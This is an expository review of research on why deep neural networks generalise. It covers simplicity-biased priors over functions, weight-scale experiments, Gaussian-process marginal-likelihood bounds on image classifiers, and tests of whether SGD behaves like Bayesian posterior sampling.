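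The counts for finite networks are less regular. Going from a perceptron to two hidden layers increased the number of complex functions in the sample, probably because the larger network can express more of them. The distribution shifted back towards simple functions between two and eight hidden layers.

### How activation and weight scale change the prior

Most evidence of this kind is correlational. ReLU networks favour simple functions and generalise, but some other property of the networks might explain why they generalise. This is hard to test with ReLUs because the scale of the weights has little effect on the labels.

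The tanh activation, by contrast, levels off at −1 and 1, so large weights push most units close to one of these values, and a small difference between two inputs can grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman showed in 2019 that the bias towards simple functions weakens in this regime for deep networks with tanh or the similar erf activation.

Mingard and colleagues show that the preference disappears in an extreme case. An infinitely wide network's outputs on any m inputs are jointly Gaussian. As the depth and the weight scale go to infinity, the correlation between the outputs on any two different inputs goes to zero. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian outputs are independent, so each input's label is a separate fair coin toss and P(f) = 2^−m for every function. With small weights and large constant terms, the correlations go to one instead,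 and all inputs tend to get the same label.

The coding argument cannot explain how strong the bias is, since changing the weight scale from 1 to 8 hardly alters the length of the network's description. The strength must depend on more specific properties of the architecture and the weights. Teney and colleagues likewise concluded in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that random networks favour simple functions because of components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation, and that other architectures can favour complex ones.

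### An experiment that weakens the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (final version January 2025), Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior affects generalisation by increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. They kept the seven binary inputs but used a tanh network with ten layers of 40 units. At σ_w = 1 the prior was very close to that of a ReLU network, while at σ_w = 8 no function appeared twice in 10^8 random draws.

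They chose target functions of varying complexity and trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no training errors. They then measured its error on the other 64 inputs. For each target, they repeated this 1,000 times with new initial weights and a new random training set. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often fails to fit Boolean functions exactly, so they used a variant that selects an example more often if the network has recently done badly on it.

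For simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than the one with σ_w = 1, although both fitted the training data perfectly. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones. For comparison, Mingard and colleagues included an unbiased learner, which chooses uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training set. Its expected error is 50% for every target.

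The networks also made different kinds of errors. At σ_w = 1, the function that training produced most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas at σ_w = 8 the functions were typically more complex.

Changing σ_w changes both the prior and the starting point of training. A network with σ_w = 8 starts from a complex function, and training might end at a complex function just because it is nearby. Mingard and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer and trained that layer to a very low squared error, which closely approximates exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process. The distributions of complexity were similar to those from ordinary training of a much smaller network, which makes the starting point less likely to be the whole explanation.

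### Why the strength of the bias matters

Even at σ_w = 8 the prior strongly favours simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* estimates that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The figure is an extrapolation, because it implies that each of these simple functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, far too small for 10^8 draws to detect. Mingard and colleagues also studied a network with five inputs. In that network the simplest functions do appear in the sample at σ_w = 8, and the same exponential trend held.

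Complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that a factor of 10^25 is not enough. About 2^K functions have a shortest description of K bits, since each additional bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the fall cancels this growth, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Zipf's law has the same consequence if simpler functions rank higher, because a function of complexity K then has a rank of about 2^K, so its probability is proportional to 2^−K.

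If P(f) falls more slowly, as 2^−αK with α below 1, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K), and complex functions dominate. The estimate of 10^25 corresponds to an α of roughly 0.65, because 2^(0.65 × 128) is about 10^25.

In an idealised calculation, about one in 2^m functions unrelated to the target fits m training labels by chance, so the unrelated functions that fit have a total prior mass of about 2^−m. The target has more prior mass than all of them combined once its prior probability exceeds 2^−m. The table assumes that complexity runs from 1 to 128 bits, with 2^K functions at each complexity K.

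| How P(f) depends on K | Share of the prior with K ≤ 64 | Examples needed for a 20-bit target | Examples needed for a 100-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−K | 50% | 27 | 107 |
| 2^−0.9K | 1.2% | 35 | 107 |
| 2^−0.65K | 0.00002% | 60 | 112 |
| the same for all functions | 5 × 10^−18 % | 128 (all) | 128 (all) |

Sixty-four training examples are more than enough to find a 20-bit target under a prior that falls as 2^−K, barely enough under one that falls as 2^−0.65K, and too few to find a 100-bit target under any prior in the table. This calculation reproduces the main pattern in the experiment, but it ignores functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is not an exact count of bits.

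Mingard and colleagues tested the same explanation by discarding every learned function above a maximum complexity. They trained on 100 inputs, which left 2^28 functions that fit, few enough to list in full for the unbiased learner. All three learners had their lowest error when the maximum equalled the complexity of the target. As the maximum rose above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly. The classical bound for a finite class also grows linearly, because each extra bit doubles the size of the class and adds ln 2/100, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the bound.

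The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed once the maximum complexity exceeded the target's, because the network rarely found more complex functions. In 10,000 samples, it produced no fitting function with a Lempel-Ziv complexity much above 70, while the network with σ_w = 8 produced none much below 70. A prior that falls as 2^−K has much the same effect as a limit on capacity, although the network can still express complex functions. This partly answers the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that learning theory gives better guarantees for small classes, not for simple functions. Simplicity helps because simple functions are few, and the prior gives them enough weight to offset the far greater number of complex ones.

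### The posterior averaged over training sets

The posterior depends on which examples happen to be in the training set. To find its typical form, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* averages Bayes' rule over all training sets of size m. The 0-1 likelihood of a function f then becomes (1 − ε(f))^m, its chance of fitting m random examples, and the average of P(S) is

⟨P(S)⟩ = Σ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m, summed over all functions.

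Replacing the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages then gives

⟨P(f|S)⟩ ≈ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m / ⟨P(S)⟩.

The prior depends only on the network, and the factor (1 − ε(f))^m depends only on the function's error on the data. The approximation is good when P(S) varies little between training sets of the same size.

The two-input perceptron shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose the target is OR and the training set is two of the inputs 01, 10 and 11, chosen at random. P(S) is 3/8 for two of the possible pairs and 1/4 for the third. The exact posterior probability of OR is 2/3 for the first two pairs and 1 for the third, and averages 0.78. The approximation divides the prior probability of OR, 1/4, by the average P(S), 1/3, and gives 0.75.

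Let ε(m) be the average error under this approximate posterior after m examples. One more example then multiplies the weight of each function by

(1 − ε(f)) / (1 − ε(m)).

Functions with a lower error than the current average gain weight, and the others lose it. As the average falls, fewer functions gain weight. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam, Solla and Denker, 1990) had already used the same factor, grouping networks by their accuracy on new inputs. It concluded that the average learning curve depends only on how accuracy is distributed among the networks before training.

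The factor (1 − ε)^m assumes independent draws, but the Boolean training sets contain no repeated inputs. The exact factor is then a ratio of binomial coefficients, which Mingard and colleagues give in an appendix. They describe the simpler factor as a close approximation for small errors and large m, but it is not very close when the training set contains half of all possible inputs. A function with four wrong labels out of 128 fits 64 distinct random examples with probability 0.060, while (1 − 4/128)^64 is 0.131. The likelihood is the same for both networks, so using the approximation affects the comparison between them less than it affects either prediction.

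There are too many functions to evaluate the formula for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. They multiplied the total prior probability at each complexity K by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors. To find these functions, they checked all roughly 276 million functions that differ from the target on at most five inputs, and sampled others that differ on more.

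The predicted distributions of complexity closely resembled those of 1,000 trained networks for simple and complex targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. Using the single best function or the best 50 at each complexity made little difference. The formula therefore captures how the complexity of the learned function depends on the prior and the data, but this comparison doesn't test whether individual functions appear with the right probabilities.

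Most functions of a given complexity fit the data far less well than the best ones, so using only the best is a drastic step. It inflates the prediction at every complexity, and the distribution has the right shape only if the inflation is about the same for all of them. Mingard and colleagues therefore rescale the predictions to sum to one. They justify the method by its success and say they would like to find a theoretical reason for it.

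### Simple targets with a low prior probability

A function with a short description can still have a low prior probability. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five binary inputs, the function whose labels repeat the pattern 1001. It outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal and ignores the other three. Despite its low Lempel-Ziv complexity, it did not appear in 10^8 random draws at σ_w = 1, and a network trained on 16 of the 32 input combinations did not generalise well. The same network learned the pattern 0011, which copies a single input. That function also has a short description, but its prior probability under the network is much higher.

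The bias did more harm with the parity function, which depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. With five inputs and 16 training examples, the network's error was higher than that of the unbiased learner. Inputs that differ in one digit always have opposite labels under parity, but random networks tend to give them the same label, which leads to wrong predictions on the test inputs. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, the network generalised well on both parity and the 1001 pattern, so enough data can overcome an unfavourable prior, at least in a system this small.

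The no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning imply that, averaged over all 2^128 targets, every learner has an error of 50% on inputs outside the training set. A learner that does better than chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others, but its average error on those others can be very close to 50%. Fewer than one target in 100 million has a description of 100 bits or less, so a learner that made no errors on any of these would need an average error of only about 50.0000004% on the rest. The preference for simple functions is therefore a good bet if real targets are usually simple, but the Boolean experiments can't establish that they are, because the experimenters chose the targets.

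The experiments also cover a much larger share of the possible inputs than any image data set does. When the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs, an average of three or four of each test input's seven nearest neighbours are in the training set. Mingard and colleagues found that increasing the weight scale also raises the error of tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they could not calculate the likelihood for images. They also could not make the preference for simple functions much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so their results show that weakening the preference increases error, but not whether strengthening it would reduce error.

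## Image classifiers: estimating the prior mass and testing the bound

Counting worked for seven binary inputs because the most common functions appeared many times in the sample. It becomes impractical for even small sets of images. Ten billion random networks would be enough to find an average labelling of about 33 images, whereas a bound of 0.134 on 10,000 images corresponds to a prior mass P(S) of about 10^−619. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore replaced the random network with a Gaussian process, a simpler kind of random function for which they could approximate P(S).

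### From a random network to a Gaussian process

A network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and the layer is wide, the sum has many small random terms, so it is close to Gaussian. By 2018, several groups had shown that the outputs of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks become jointly Gaussian at infinite width.

The outputs have a mean of zero, so their distribution depends only on their covariance matrix K. The entry of K for two images is the product of the network's outputs on them, averaged over random parameters. The function that gives this entry, called the kernel, depends on the architecture and on the variances of the weights and constant terms.

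Fully connected ReLU networks have an exact kernel. Suppose there are no constant terms, and two images, treated as lists of pixel values, form an angle θ. The correlation between their outputs is cos θ with no hidden layer, and with one hidden layer it is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

When two images are 60 degrees apart, the hidden layer raises their correlation from 0.5 to 0.61. When they are perpendicular, it raises the correlation from 0 to 0.32, because ReLU activations are never negative. With the symmetric activations in the width theorem of Alexander and colleagues, the correlation between perpendicular images would stay at zero.

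P(S) depends only on the signs of the outputs, because a positive output gives label 1 and a negative output gives label 0. Two images whose outputs have correlation ρ get the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.71 when ρ is 0.61. The prior mass is then 0.35 for the labels 1 and 1, and 0.15 for the labels 1 and 0. Each would be 0.25 if the labels were independent coin tosses. P(S) is therefore large when images that are similar under the kernel tend to have the same label.

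For more complex architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated the kernel K by sampling. They drew one random network for every ten training images and averaged the products of the activations in the last hidden layer. With M networks and n units in that layer, the error in each entry of K is of order 1/√(Mn), or about 0.0008 for 15,000 images (1,500 networks) and 1,024 units. The resulting error in ln P(S) is harder to judge because it depends on the whole matrix.

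### Expectation propagation

P(S) has an exact formula for the pair of images, but no general one exists for four or more. For 10,000 images, P(S) is the probability that 10,000 correlated Gaussian outputs all have the correct sign. Expectation propagation (EP) approximates this probability by replacing each sign condition, which is either met or not, with a Gaussian curve of adjustable height, centre and width. The estimate of P(S) is the total volume under the product of these curves and the Gaussian prior, which can be calculated directly.

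The algorithm adjusts the curves one image at a time. It removes the curve for one image, restores the exact sign condition, and calculates the volume, mean and variance of the result. It then fits a new curve that reproduces these three values. When the curves stop changing, the total volume is the estimate of P(S). The running time grows as the cube of the number of images, and Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 images.

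In the 2018 calculations, Valle Pérez and colleagues also replaced the sharp threshold at zero with a probit, a smooth curve along which the probability of label 1 rises from 0 to 1 as the output increases. This is equivalent to adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every output before taking its sign. The noise has little effect when the outputs are large, but when they are small it determines most of the labels, and the estimate of P(S) approaches 2^−m, the probability of getting the same labels by tossing a fair coin.

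### How accurate the estimates are

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the approximations on ten random MNIST images, which have only 1,024 possible labellings. They sampled ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and counted how often each labelling appeared. The frequencies agreed very closely with those from the corresponding Gaussian process, but the plot omits the rarest labellings because it shows only those that appeared in both samples.

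The EP estimates also correlated with the network's frequencies but appeared to be too high. An overestimate of P(S) makes the bound too small. This test did not check EP's accuracy for rare labellings, because ten million draws reveal probabilities only down to about 10^−7.

For 1,000 images, direct sampling was impossible, so Valle Pérez and colleagues compared EP with the Laplace approximation, which places a single Gaussian around the most probable outputs. The two estimates of ln P(S) differed by less than about 10%. This is a weaker check than the first, because both methods use Gaussian approximations and could share an error.

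An error of 10% in ln P(S) would change P(S) by a factor of about 10^62 but would move the bound only from 0.134 to 0.122 or 0.146. The effect of finite width is less certain. A layer of 784 units is wide compared with ten images but narrow compared with 10,000, so close agreement on ten images doesn't establish that the Gaussian process gives the right P(S) for a whole training set.

### The bounds of 2018

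Valle Pérez and colleagues turned three image data sets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), into two-class problems by labelling the first five classes 0 and the rest 1. They trained a convolutional network with four hidden layers and a fully connected network with one, on 10,000 images each, until there were no training errors.

The last column of the table converts each bound back into −log2 P(S) per training label, assuming δ = 0.05. For comparison, labels from coin tosses need one bit each.

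| Network | Data set | Test error | Bound | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.28 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.96 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.031 | 0.169 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.30 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 0.341 | 0.518 | 1.05 |

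For both networks, the bound ranks the three data sets in the same order as the test error. It is also lower for the convolutional network on every data set, although the two networks have almost the same error on Fashion-MNIST.

Researchers usually call an error bound vacuous if it is 1 or more. The marginal-likelihood bound is never vacuous in this sense, because it limits −ln(1 − ε), which goes to infinity as ε approaches 1. With two equally common classes, a better standard is 0.5, the error of random guessing. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST bounds are far below 0.5, but the CIFAR-10 bound is only just below it for the convolutional network and above it for the fully connected one.

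The value of 1.05 bits would mean that the fully connected prior gives the CIFAR-10 labels a slightly lower probability than coin tosses would, even though the trained network classifies 66% of test images correctly. This could happen if the posterior makes many confident mistakes while the training set is still small. The estimate could also be wrong.

The bounds also depend on the assumed spread of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard deviation parameter of 1 for the convolutional network and 10 for the fully connected one. With a value of 1 for the fully connected network, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. Trying several values adds almost nothing to the bound, but it makes a correct ranking of similar data sets weak evidence.

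They also measured the variance of the weights after training and found it was about a tenth of the values used in their calculations. With the measured variances, every bound was above 50%, whatever the labels. They suggest that gradient descent may favour better functions than random sampling does. The probit may partly explain the high bounds, because small weights produce small outputs, and the noise it adds then makes the labels nearly random.

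### Random labels

Valle Pérez and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task by randomising an increasing share of the 10,000 training labels. As the share grew, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, while the test error and the bound both rose, for both networks on all three data sets. Valle-Pérez and Louis later found the same trend for a four-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with two hidden layers.

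Some of this rise is unavoidable. If coin tosses replace a fifth of the labels, about a tenth of all labels will be wrong. By the entropy calculation for noisy labels, −log2 P(S) will then almost always be at least about 0.47 bits per label under any prior, so the bound will usually be at least about 0.28. With completely random labels, the bound will usually be at least about 0.5 under any prior. The low bound for the true MNIST labels is therefore the stronger evidence, because a prior unsuited to the images would give a bound near 0.5 even without corruption.

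Valle Pérez and colleagues also looked for simplicity bias in a larger network. They drew 250 random parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded the labels it gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and used the Gaussian process to estimate the probability of each labelling. The probabilities varied by many orders of magnitude and correlated strongly with the critical sample ratio, a measure of complexity based on how close the images are to the boundary between the two labels. This result agrees with the counts for Boolean functions, but the probabilities are estimates, and the sample contains only labellings that a random network produced.

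### Nineteen architectures

Two networks and three data sets are too few to test whether the bound follows the error in general. In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis ran over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five data sets. The architectures included fully connected and plain convolutional networks as well as larger designs such as ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet. They added EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) to the original three data sets. They used only two-class problems and trained every network to zero training error.

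With large enough training sets, the bound ranked the data sets correctly for every architecture. It also fell with the number of examples at roughly the same rate as the error. The exponents of the learning curves depended mainly on the data set. The exponents for the bound correlated well with those for the error, but their absolute values differed, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute to systematic errors in EP. For a fully connected network on EMNIST, the bound reproduced a sudden drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 examples, but for other architectures it matched only the overall trend.

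They also estimated the exponents from the ratio of the bound to the error. Their power-law theorem implies that this ratio approaches 1/(1 − α) if the error falls as m^−α and the theorem's variance condition holds. In the 2018 results for the convolutional network, the ratio is 5.8 for MNIST, 2.5 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which would give exponents of 0.83, 0.59 and 0.34. The theorem could therefore explain why the bound is proportionally loosest on the easiest data, where the error falls fastest. But these exponents are rough, because approximation errors and differences between trained networks and the posterior also affect the ratio.

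Valle-Pérez and Louis compared architectures in three ways:

- **Pooling.** Pooling layers combine the activations of neighbouring image regions. On 1,000 KMNIST images, the error was highest without pooling, lower with max pooling and lowest with average pooling. The bound had the same order.
- **Depth.** For convolutional networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images, the bound closely followed the change in error as they added layers.
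- **Architecture family.** With 15,000 training images, the bound and the error of the larger designs correlated clearly on all five data sets.

The last comparison leaves out the fully connected and plain convolutional networks, which are included in an appendix. Their errors were often much higher and sometimes did not match the bound. The correlation also disappeared when the training set was too small. The larger designs differed only slightly in error, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining mismatches came from EP or from differences between training and posterior sampling.

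A Gaussian process represents an infinitely wide network, so the estimated P(S) cannot be used to predict how the error changes with width. The theorem would still apply to a finite network if one could calculate its P(S), and Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest using known corrections for finite width.

The choice of optimiser is a more basic omission, because P(S) depends only on the prior and the training data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the learning curves were closer to a power law with batches of 256 images than with batches of 32, but the estimated P(S) is the same for both. Valle-Pérez and Louis regard such effects as secondary to the question of why large networks generalise at all.

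### Flatness and the probability of one function

P(S) is the same for any two networks with the same architecture and training set, so it cannot explain why their errors differ. The prior probability P(f) of the function each network computes might explain the difference. In their 2021 study of flatness, Zhang and colleagues compared log P(f) with sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise within a small box around the trained parameters and is low at flat minima.

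The experiments required networks that fitted the training data equally well but had different test errors. Each network was therefore trained until it fitted both the real training set and an "attack set" of wrongly labelled images. The attack set ranged from empty to as large as the training set, and larger attack sets gave higher test errors. The MNIST experiments used 500 training and 1,000 test images, and a network with two hidden layers of 40 units. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 5,000 training and 2,000 test images of cars and cats, with a fully connected network and with ResNet-50.

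In all three cases, the test error followed log P(f) closely, while its relation to flatness was much more scattered. When the fully connected networks were trained instead with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, the correlation between flatness and error broke down, but the correlation with log P(f) was virtually unchanged. For ResNet-50 with Adam, the flatness correlation weakened less.

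Zhang and colleagues also kept training one network on MNIST after it reached zero training error at epoch 140. Its sharpness continued to fall, although its function, and so log P(f), stayed the same. At epoch 639 they rescaled successive layers by a factor of 5.9, which left the function unchanged. The sharpness jumped, then fell quickly as training continued. The steep gradients briefly pushed the network away from zero training error before it returned to nearly the same function.

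These results show that flatness at a single parameter setting is an unreliable guide to error, but not that it is meaningless. Among the 1,000 functions that training found most often in the seven-input Boolean network, those with higher prior probability were generally flatter. Zhang and colleagues describe flatness as an imperfect local measure of the volume that P(f) measures globally.

The comparison also favours P(f) somewhat. Zhang and colleagues defined a function by its labels on both the training and test images, so log P(f) uses the network's predictions on the test images, though not their true labels. Sharpness uses only the training loss. There are also about 6 × 10^139 ways to mislabel 100 of 1,000 test images, so functions with that many errors have an average prior probability of at most about 10^−140. For functions with ten errors, the limit is about 10^−24. P(f) must therefore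 fall to some extent as error rises. Counting alone doesn't explain why the relation was so close for the functions that training found, and Zhang and colleagues know of no tight bound on the error of an individual function in terms of P(f).

### Other bounds that are better than trivial

Most earlier bounds for neural networks were vacuous. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe an important exception from 2017. Dziugaite and Roy searched a large family of Gaussian distributions over the weights for one that gave a small PAC-Bayes bound, and they obtained a bound below 1 even though the network had many more parameters than training examples. Their bound covers the average error of a network with random noise added to its weights, not the error of the original trained network. It also takes a lot of computation.

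Two other approaches in the same survey gave useful values under narrower conditions. Cao and Gu's 2019 bounds for very wide networks were below 1 but approached 1 once more than 20% of the labels were corrupted. Kuzborskij and Lampert obtained very tight bounds in 2017 for networks that see each training example only once, which is not how people usually train image classifiers.

Compression is another way to obtain a bound. If a program can store a network's function in a file of L bits, a suitable code gives that function a prior probability of 2^−L, so L ln 2 replaces ln 1/P(f) in the single-function bound. With 10,000 images, a bound of 0.134 requires a file of at most about 1,930 bits, or 241 bytes. The corresponding value of −log2 P(S) in the 2018 estimate is about 2,060 bits, but P(S) is the total prior probability of all the interpolating functions, so no single one of them has to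 be compressible to a short file. Anyone can check a file's length exactly, without a Gaussian process or EP, but the resulting bound covers only the compressed network. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues obtained bounds below 1 for compressed networks on large image data sets, though Valle-Pérez and Louis describe these bounds as still very loose.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues have since applied compression bounds to language models. The 0-1 likelihood cannot be used here because no model predicts every next word of its training text correctly, so the consistent set is empty. A bound for one compressed function can allow for training errors. For instance, if a trillion training examples were independent, McAllester's square-root bound would put the error of a network stored in one gigabyte at most 0.053 above its training error. Successive words are not independent, so bounds for language models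 must account for the dependence or treat whole documents as the examples. These bounds are evidence that large trained models are compressible relative to their data, whereas the estimates of P(S) are evidence about random networks before training.

### Whether the estimate is a guarantee

If P(S) is exact, the marginal-likelihood theorem guarantees a bound on the error of a classifier sampled from the posterior. The published values of the bound lack this guarantee because they rely on a Gaussian process, an approximate likelihood and EP, and nobody has proved a limit on the combined error. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge the lack of rigorous limits on any errors from the Gaussian process and EP. Applying the result to a trained network also assumes that training resembles posterior sampling.

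For the convolutional network on MNIST, the true value of ln 1/P(S) would have to be almost five times the estimate for the labels to be no more probable than under coin tosses. An error of that size seems unlikely, since EP and the Laplace approximation agree to within about 10%. For CIFAR-10, an error of 5% would be enough. The estimates therefore support the claim that random convolutional networks favour the true MNIST labels, but they do not establish whether the same is true for CIFAR-10.

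A rigorous bound is possible in principle. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any distribution over functions, so one could replace the posterior with a distribution that includes only interpolating functions and is simple enough for an exact calculation. The resulting bound would be valid, though larger than the posterior's. It would avoid the uncertainty due to expectation propagation (EP) and hold for the Gaussian process itself. Extending it to a network of finite width would need a separate argument.

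An ordinary test set is much better than the marginal-likelihood bound for certifying the error of one trained network. If a network mislabels 2.3% of 10,000 independent test images, its error is below about 2.6% with 95% confidence, however it was trained. For the same task, the bound is 13.4%. The bound is still useful because it uses only the training data and relates the error to a property of the untrained network.

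## Do trained networks follow the posterior?

The marginal-likelihood bound limits the error of a network drawn from the posterior, but people usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. SGD doesn't explicitly use the prior probability of a function, so experiments are needed to test whether it finds functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

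Valle Pérez and colleagues made a small first test in 2018 with the network that has seven binary inputs. They trained it many times on 118 of the 128 possible inputs, so 1,024 functions fit each training set. They used Adam and the same variant of SGD as the later Boolean experiments. They then compared how often training found each function with a Gaussian-process estimate of its posterior probability, averaging both over training sets. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. The correlation was much weaker when the assumed prior had a standard deviation parameter of 1 instead of 10 for the weights and constant terms.

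### Counting the results of a million trainings

Mingard and colleagues extended the test to images in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They fixed a training set and 100 test images, and then repeated three steps:

1. Draw the initial parameters at random.
2. Train until the first epoch (pass through the training data) that ends with no training errors.
3. Record the network's labels for the test images as a string of 100 zeros and ones.

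For most settings, they repeated this 10^4 to 10^6 times, discarding runs that never fitted the training data. The fraction of runs that end in a given string estimates the probability that training finds the corresponding function.

They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process in two ways. For networks trained with squared error, they treated the two labels as −1 and 1, and required the outputs on the training images to match them up to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.045. This posterior has an exact formula, so they could sample from it and take the signs of the outputs on the test images. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, they used the 0-1 likelihood and estimated P(f)/P(S) by expectation propagation (EP). The first method avoids the errors of EP, but it conditions on outputs close to −1 or 1, which is stricter than the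 theorem's condition that every output has the correct sign.

The test set had to be small because doubling it roughly squares the number of runs needed. A function that appears once in a thousand runs on 100 test images would appear about once in a million runs on 200.

### The main comparison

The main experiment trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images and squared-error loss. There are about 10^30 ways to label the 100 test images, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. Each labelling's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

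A million training runs and a million posterior draws had 913 functions in common. These functions accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the draws.

The 913 functions provide far fewer than 913 independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that the error rate varies by many orders of magnitude from one test image to another, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a labelling is therefore close to a product of one factor per image. For example, ten difficult images would have 1,024 possible labellings, whose probabilities would depend almost entirely on ten error rates. Much of the agreement arises because SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on the same images.

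Any accurate classifier might struggle with the same badly written digits. A comparison with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, partly answers this concern. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior. But the functions it produced in ten million samples accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs and 77.5% of the posterior draws, because it strongly favoured a single function with two errors. Methods can therefore have similar accuracy on the same images without having similar distributions over functions, and the posterior matched SGD better than this idealised version of gradient descent did. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps caused the poorer match. A classifier unrelated to neural networks would have been a stronger control.

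### Where the agreement holds and where it fails

The same paper also tests other networks and datasets. One network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text word by word and was trained on 45,000 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. Another is a fully connected network trained on 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere. All the results below use squared error. The last two columns give the share of training runs and the share of posterior draws that produced functions found by both methods.

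| Network and data | Error after training | Error of the posterior | Shared functions, share of trainings | Shared functions, share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
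| Fully connected, MNIST, 1,000 images | 2.68% | 5.29% | about 40% | not given |
| Fully connected, MNIST, 20% of labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

In the convolutional experiment, both methods produced the same single function more than 99% of the time, so the result is less informative than it looks. A separate experiment with Adam and cross-entropy is more informative about architecture. Adding max pooling to the convolutional network made the function with the fewest errors more probable under both training and the posterior, and reduced the error after training from 2.25% to 1.96%.

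The lower overlap for the LSTM may only reflect the small sample of 2,200 trainings. Mingard and colleagues also trained the LSTM with cross-entropy and found a reasonable correlation. But they had to multiply the EP estimates by about 115,000 to make them sum to one, so only the relative sizes of those estimates are meaningful for this network.

Training and the posterior clearly differ in the last two rows. With 1,000 training images, networks trained with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, had about half the posterior's error. The gap narrowed with more data. The networks' error was 1.24% against the posterior's 1.98% with 5,000 images, and 1.14% against 1.61% with 10,000. With randomised labels, however, the trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the posterior.

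Mingard and colleagues attribute the result for randomised labels to the posterior's weaker bias. If one function fills vastly more of parameter space than any other, almost any search will find it, but when the differences in volume are smaller, other factors can affect which function the search finds. The same reasoning would apply to small training sets. It also implies that the close match on 10,000 clean MNIST images is a poor guide to harder tasks, and they suggest that the optimiser may matter more where errors are more common.

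### What the optimiser adds

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't explain any difference between optimisers. With cross-entropy and batches of 128 MNIST images, the average error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad.

Batch size mattered about as much. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times as large lowered the error with batches of 512 to 2.14%, close to the result for batches of 128. With squared-error loss, the error instead fell from 1.88% to 1.22% as the batch size rose from 32 to 128. Training with Adam and cross-entropy for another 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data lowered the error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior's.

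Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the practical problem of making them generalise better. A factor of 2.6 between optimisers is small for the first question but large for the second. An average function that fits the training data mislabels half of the test images, while the posterior mislabels 1.6% of them and the optimisers between 1.0% and 2.7%. The posterior therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over chance, but it doesn't help someone choose between Adam and RMSprop.

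### Is the prior the source of the bias?

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map, not a special property of SGD, is the main reason why large networks generalise. The posterior has a low error without any gradient descent, so gradient descent is not necessary for a low error on these tasks, at least for a Gaussian process. This does not directly establish that the prior also explains why trained networks generalise, because gradient descent could have its own bias towards the same functions.

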